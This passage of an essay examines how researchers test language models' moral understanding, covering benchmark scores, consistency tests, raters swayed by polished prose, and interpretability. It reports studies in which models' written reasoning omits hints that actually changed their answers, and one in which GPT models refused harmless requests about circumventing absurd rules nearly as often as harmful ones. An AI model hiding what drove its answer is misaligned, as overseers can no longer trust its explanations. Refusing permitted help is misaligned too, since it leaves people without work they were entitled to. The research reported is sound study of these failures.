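Chiu and colleagues tested 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. MINT Lab reports that the models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 41.5% on those about combining different considerations logically. Skill in mathematics or programming didn't predict a good score.

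Zhu and Lazar think these results make the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models had just answered the question, and a sensible adviser wouldn't mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the criteria too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the philosophers' points and GPT-5.4's covered 88%, compared with 71% and 68% for their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's instructions on how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points.

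This criticism of the original marks is fair, but Zhu and Lazar's figures show that the new task has its own problem.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered when writing criteria | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |

The last two are small, much older models. They did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria but far worse at answering. It seems unlikely that they understand morality as well as it does. Writing a long list of things that might matter is probably easy, and the models differ in how well they decide which of those things matter in a given case and what follows from them. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks measure different things, and that writing criteria shows what a model knows but not how well it can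 organise that knowledge into an answer, though the answer is what a patient asking for advice receives.

Both tasks reward saying things, as Kohlberg's interviews did, so Sliwa's Julie would score close to nothing.

Lazar now thinks the harder test is whether a model's judgments fit together across many cases. He and two colleagues took statements that vary in one obviously good or bad respect and arranged versions of each in seven steps. For instance, the steps might be saving one person, saving five, saving ten, and so on. When asked directly, the models put about 97% of the steps in the right order. The researchers then had them choose repeatedly between each step and an unrelated option, such as protecting a forest. A model that prefers saving ten people to saving five should choose saving ten over protecting the forest at least as often as it chooses saving five. The best models scored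 only between 70% and 80% for this kind of consistency.

These choices were artificial, and Lazar doesn't expect them to predict what a model would do in practice. Still, if a person knew that ten lives were better than five but was more willing to give up ten than five for a forest, we would wonder what the first judgment meant to her.

### What ratings show when polish is cheap

All these tests are meant to measure content. Raters who read a whole answer also respond to its manner, and language models surpassed most people in manner some time ago.

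In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues asked American adults to rate short explanations of why various acts were wrong. People had written some of the explanations, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written the others. Participants didn't know this, and they rated the model's explanations higher in almost every respect, including trustworthiness. When then told that a computer had written some, they identified which ones more often than chance would predict. In a 2025 paper by Dillion and colleagues, people rated advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

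These findings were startling at the time, because only a few years earlier no program could discuss an unfamiliar moral problem sensibly. They no longer are, because anyone who uses a current model expects its advice to be clear, calm and considerate. We need to know how much we can infer from those qualities about whether the model understands a moral situation.

A calm, balanced page about what the hospital owes the patient is hard for a person to write, so it usually means she has thought about the question. A model can produce one in seconds, and Lazar points out that current models can easily justify any side of a question. If a model would have defended silence in the same calm, balanced way, its manner is no evidence that it understands why silence is wrong.

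Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think it can happen even to people who know they are talking to a computer. Lazar adds that length and style often sway raters. This concern applies to Aharoni's and Dillion's results, and to his own group's first study, which relied on people choosing between pairs of answers.

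Researchers could reduce the problem by rewriting every answer in the same plain style and at the same length before anyone rates it. They could also include some well-written bad answers to check whether style sways the raters. For example, a patient's mistaken dose might be impossible to explain without revealing the diagnosis of the woman in the next bed. If raters prefer an elegant answer that overlooks this woman to a clumsy one that mentions her, they are judging the prose rather than the moral understanding.

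None of this addresses how a speaker treats the listener, which is the kind of manner that counts as a criterion of understanding. Suppose the patient writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that she has just found out about the dose and can't stop shaking, and it replies with nine well-organised paragraphs on her legal rights. Each paragraph might score highly on its own, but together they leave her no room to say what is frightening her. A reply that asked one question might be much better, but that would depend on how the chatbot used her answer, which a rating of a single message can't capture.

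The chatbot also gets little credit for timing, because she chose when to start the conversation. A system that reads patients' charts and decides when to alert somebody would give us more to judge.

### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps resemble the note that the lawyer wrote before he knew anyone would ask for his reasons, but the steps users see may not be the ones the model actually took. Chiu and colleagues, who scored these steps as well as final answers, note that for models such as OpenAI's, the visible version tends to be a generated summary.

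Even a model's full written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two early models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question too, and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

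This is the chair's test of an operative reason, and it works better on a model than on the lawyer because a model can answer each version of the question without remembering the other. But most of the questions in these experiments were about facts or logic, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the exact percentages may not apply to moral questions or to current models.

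In a study that MINT Lab describes, Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem, where someone must choose whom a runaway tram will hit. The models appealed more to duties and rights when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. A person might sincerely hold both kinds of reason, but if the kind she gives depends on whether we ask before or after she decides, we should hesitate to treat either as a full account of how she decided.

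Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced some of these in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

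In principle, researchers could use this approach on the wrong dose by finding the internal activity that goes with the risk of a lawsuit, suppressing it, and seeing whether the model still recommends telling the patient, which nobody can do with the lawyer. But the researchers would first have to know they had found the right activity. A pattern that responds to the word "entitled" might have little to do with anyone's entitlements, and suppressing one route to a verdict may leave another intact. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) concludes that such methods can identify causes within smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict is based on what is morally important.

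The same paper proposes challenging the steps of a model's argument, on the theory that the right questions should expose an imitation. A model that says the patient is entitled to know might be asked why she is entitled and whether she could give up that entitlement. These questions are a good way to find out whether the model can use the reason, but they can't show that the reason produced the verdict.

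### Failures that people share

People also give reasons that didn't influence them, let irrelevant things affect their judgments, and contradict themselves. In a study described by MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues asked people and two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, about general moral values and then about particular cases. The models' stated values accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgments of the cases. People's stated values accounted for more, but still only between 17% and 38%.

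We could conclude that the models' failures don't count against them, because it would be unfair to hold a machine to a standard that no person meets. When people in the Lund survey defended a reversed answer, nobody decided that they lacked moral understanding. If a sad story can shift a judge's sentence, we say that the story influenced her without concluding that she has no idea what justice is.

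The opposite reading starts from Graff's point that we learn less about a machine from a few good answers than we do about the nurse. A model's consistency therefore matters more as evidence, and each failure counts more against it. Lazar also defends the higher standard, arguing that colleagues, courts and other people's disapproval limit the damage from human inconsistency, while models don't yet have many comparable checks.

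Only some of these failures count against a model's understanding. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves a hint out of its reasoning, this shows that its explanations are poor evidence of how it reaches its answers. It may still understand the question, just as the lawyer who doesn't mention the lawsuit may still see what the patient is owed. But if a model misses the patient's false belief whenever the chart describes it blandly, that counts against its understanding, as it would against a nurse's. Models from 2025 seem to have failed in this second way more often than those from 2026, although the newer tests may have been easier.

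Many of these tests have no human scores to compare with the models'. Nobody gave the 1,000 noisy cases to people, and philosophers didn't answer the *MoReBench* dilemmas under the same conditions as the models. We therefore don't know whether a thoughtful person would also get 70%.

Other failures may not show whether a model understands. Lazar and his colleagues asked models to help people get around absurd, unjust or illegitimate rules where doing so would harm nobody, and included other requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them noticeably better. Lazar thinks the GPT models could tell a rule with a point from one like the ban on looking at hedgehogs by moonlight, and blames their refusals on training that rewards obedience to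 authority. Similarly, a clerk who enforces a rule because his manager told him to may still know that it is silly. To find out whether a model can tell the difference, we would have to ask it to assess the rule rather than help us break it.
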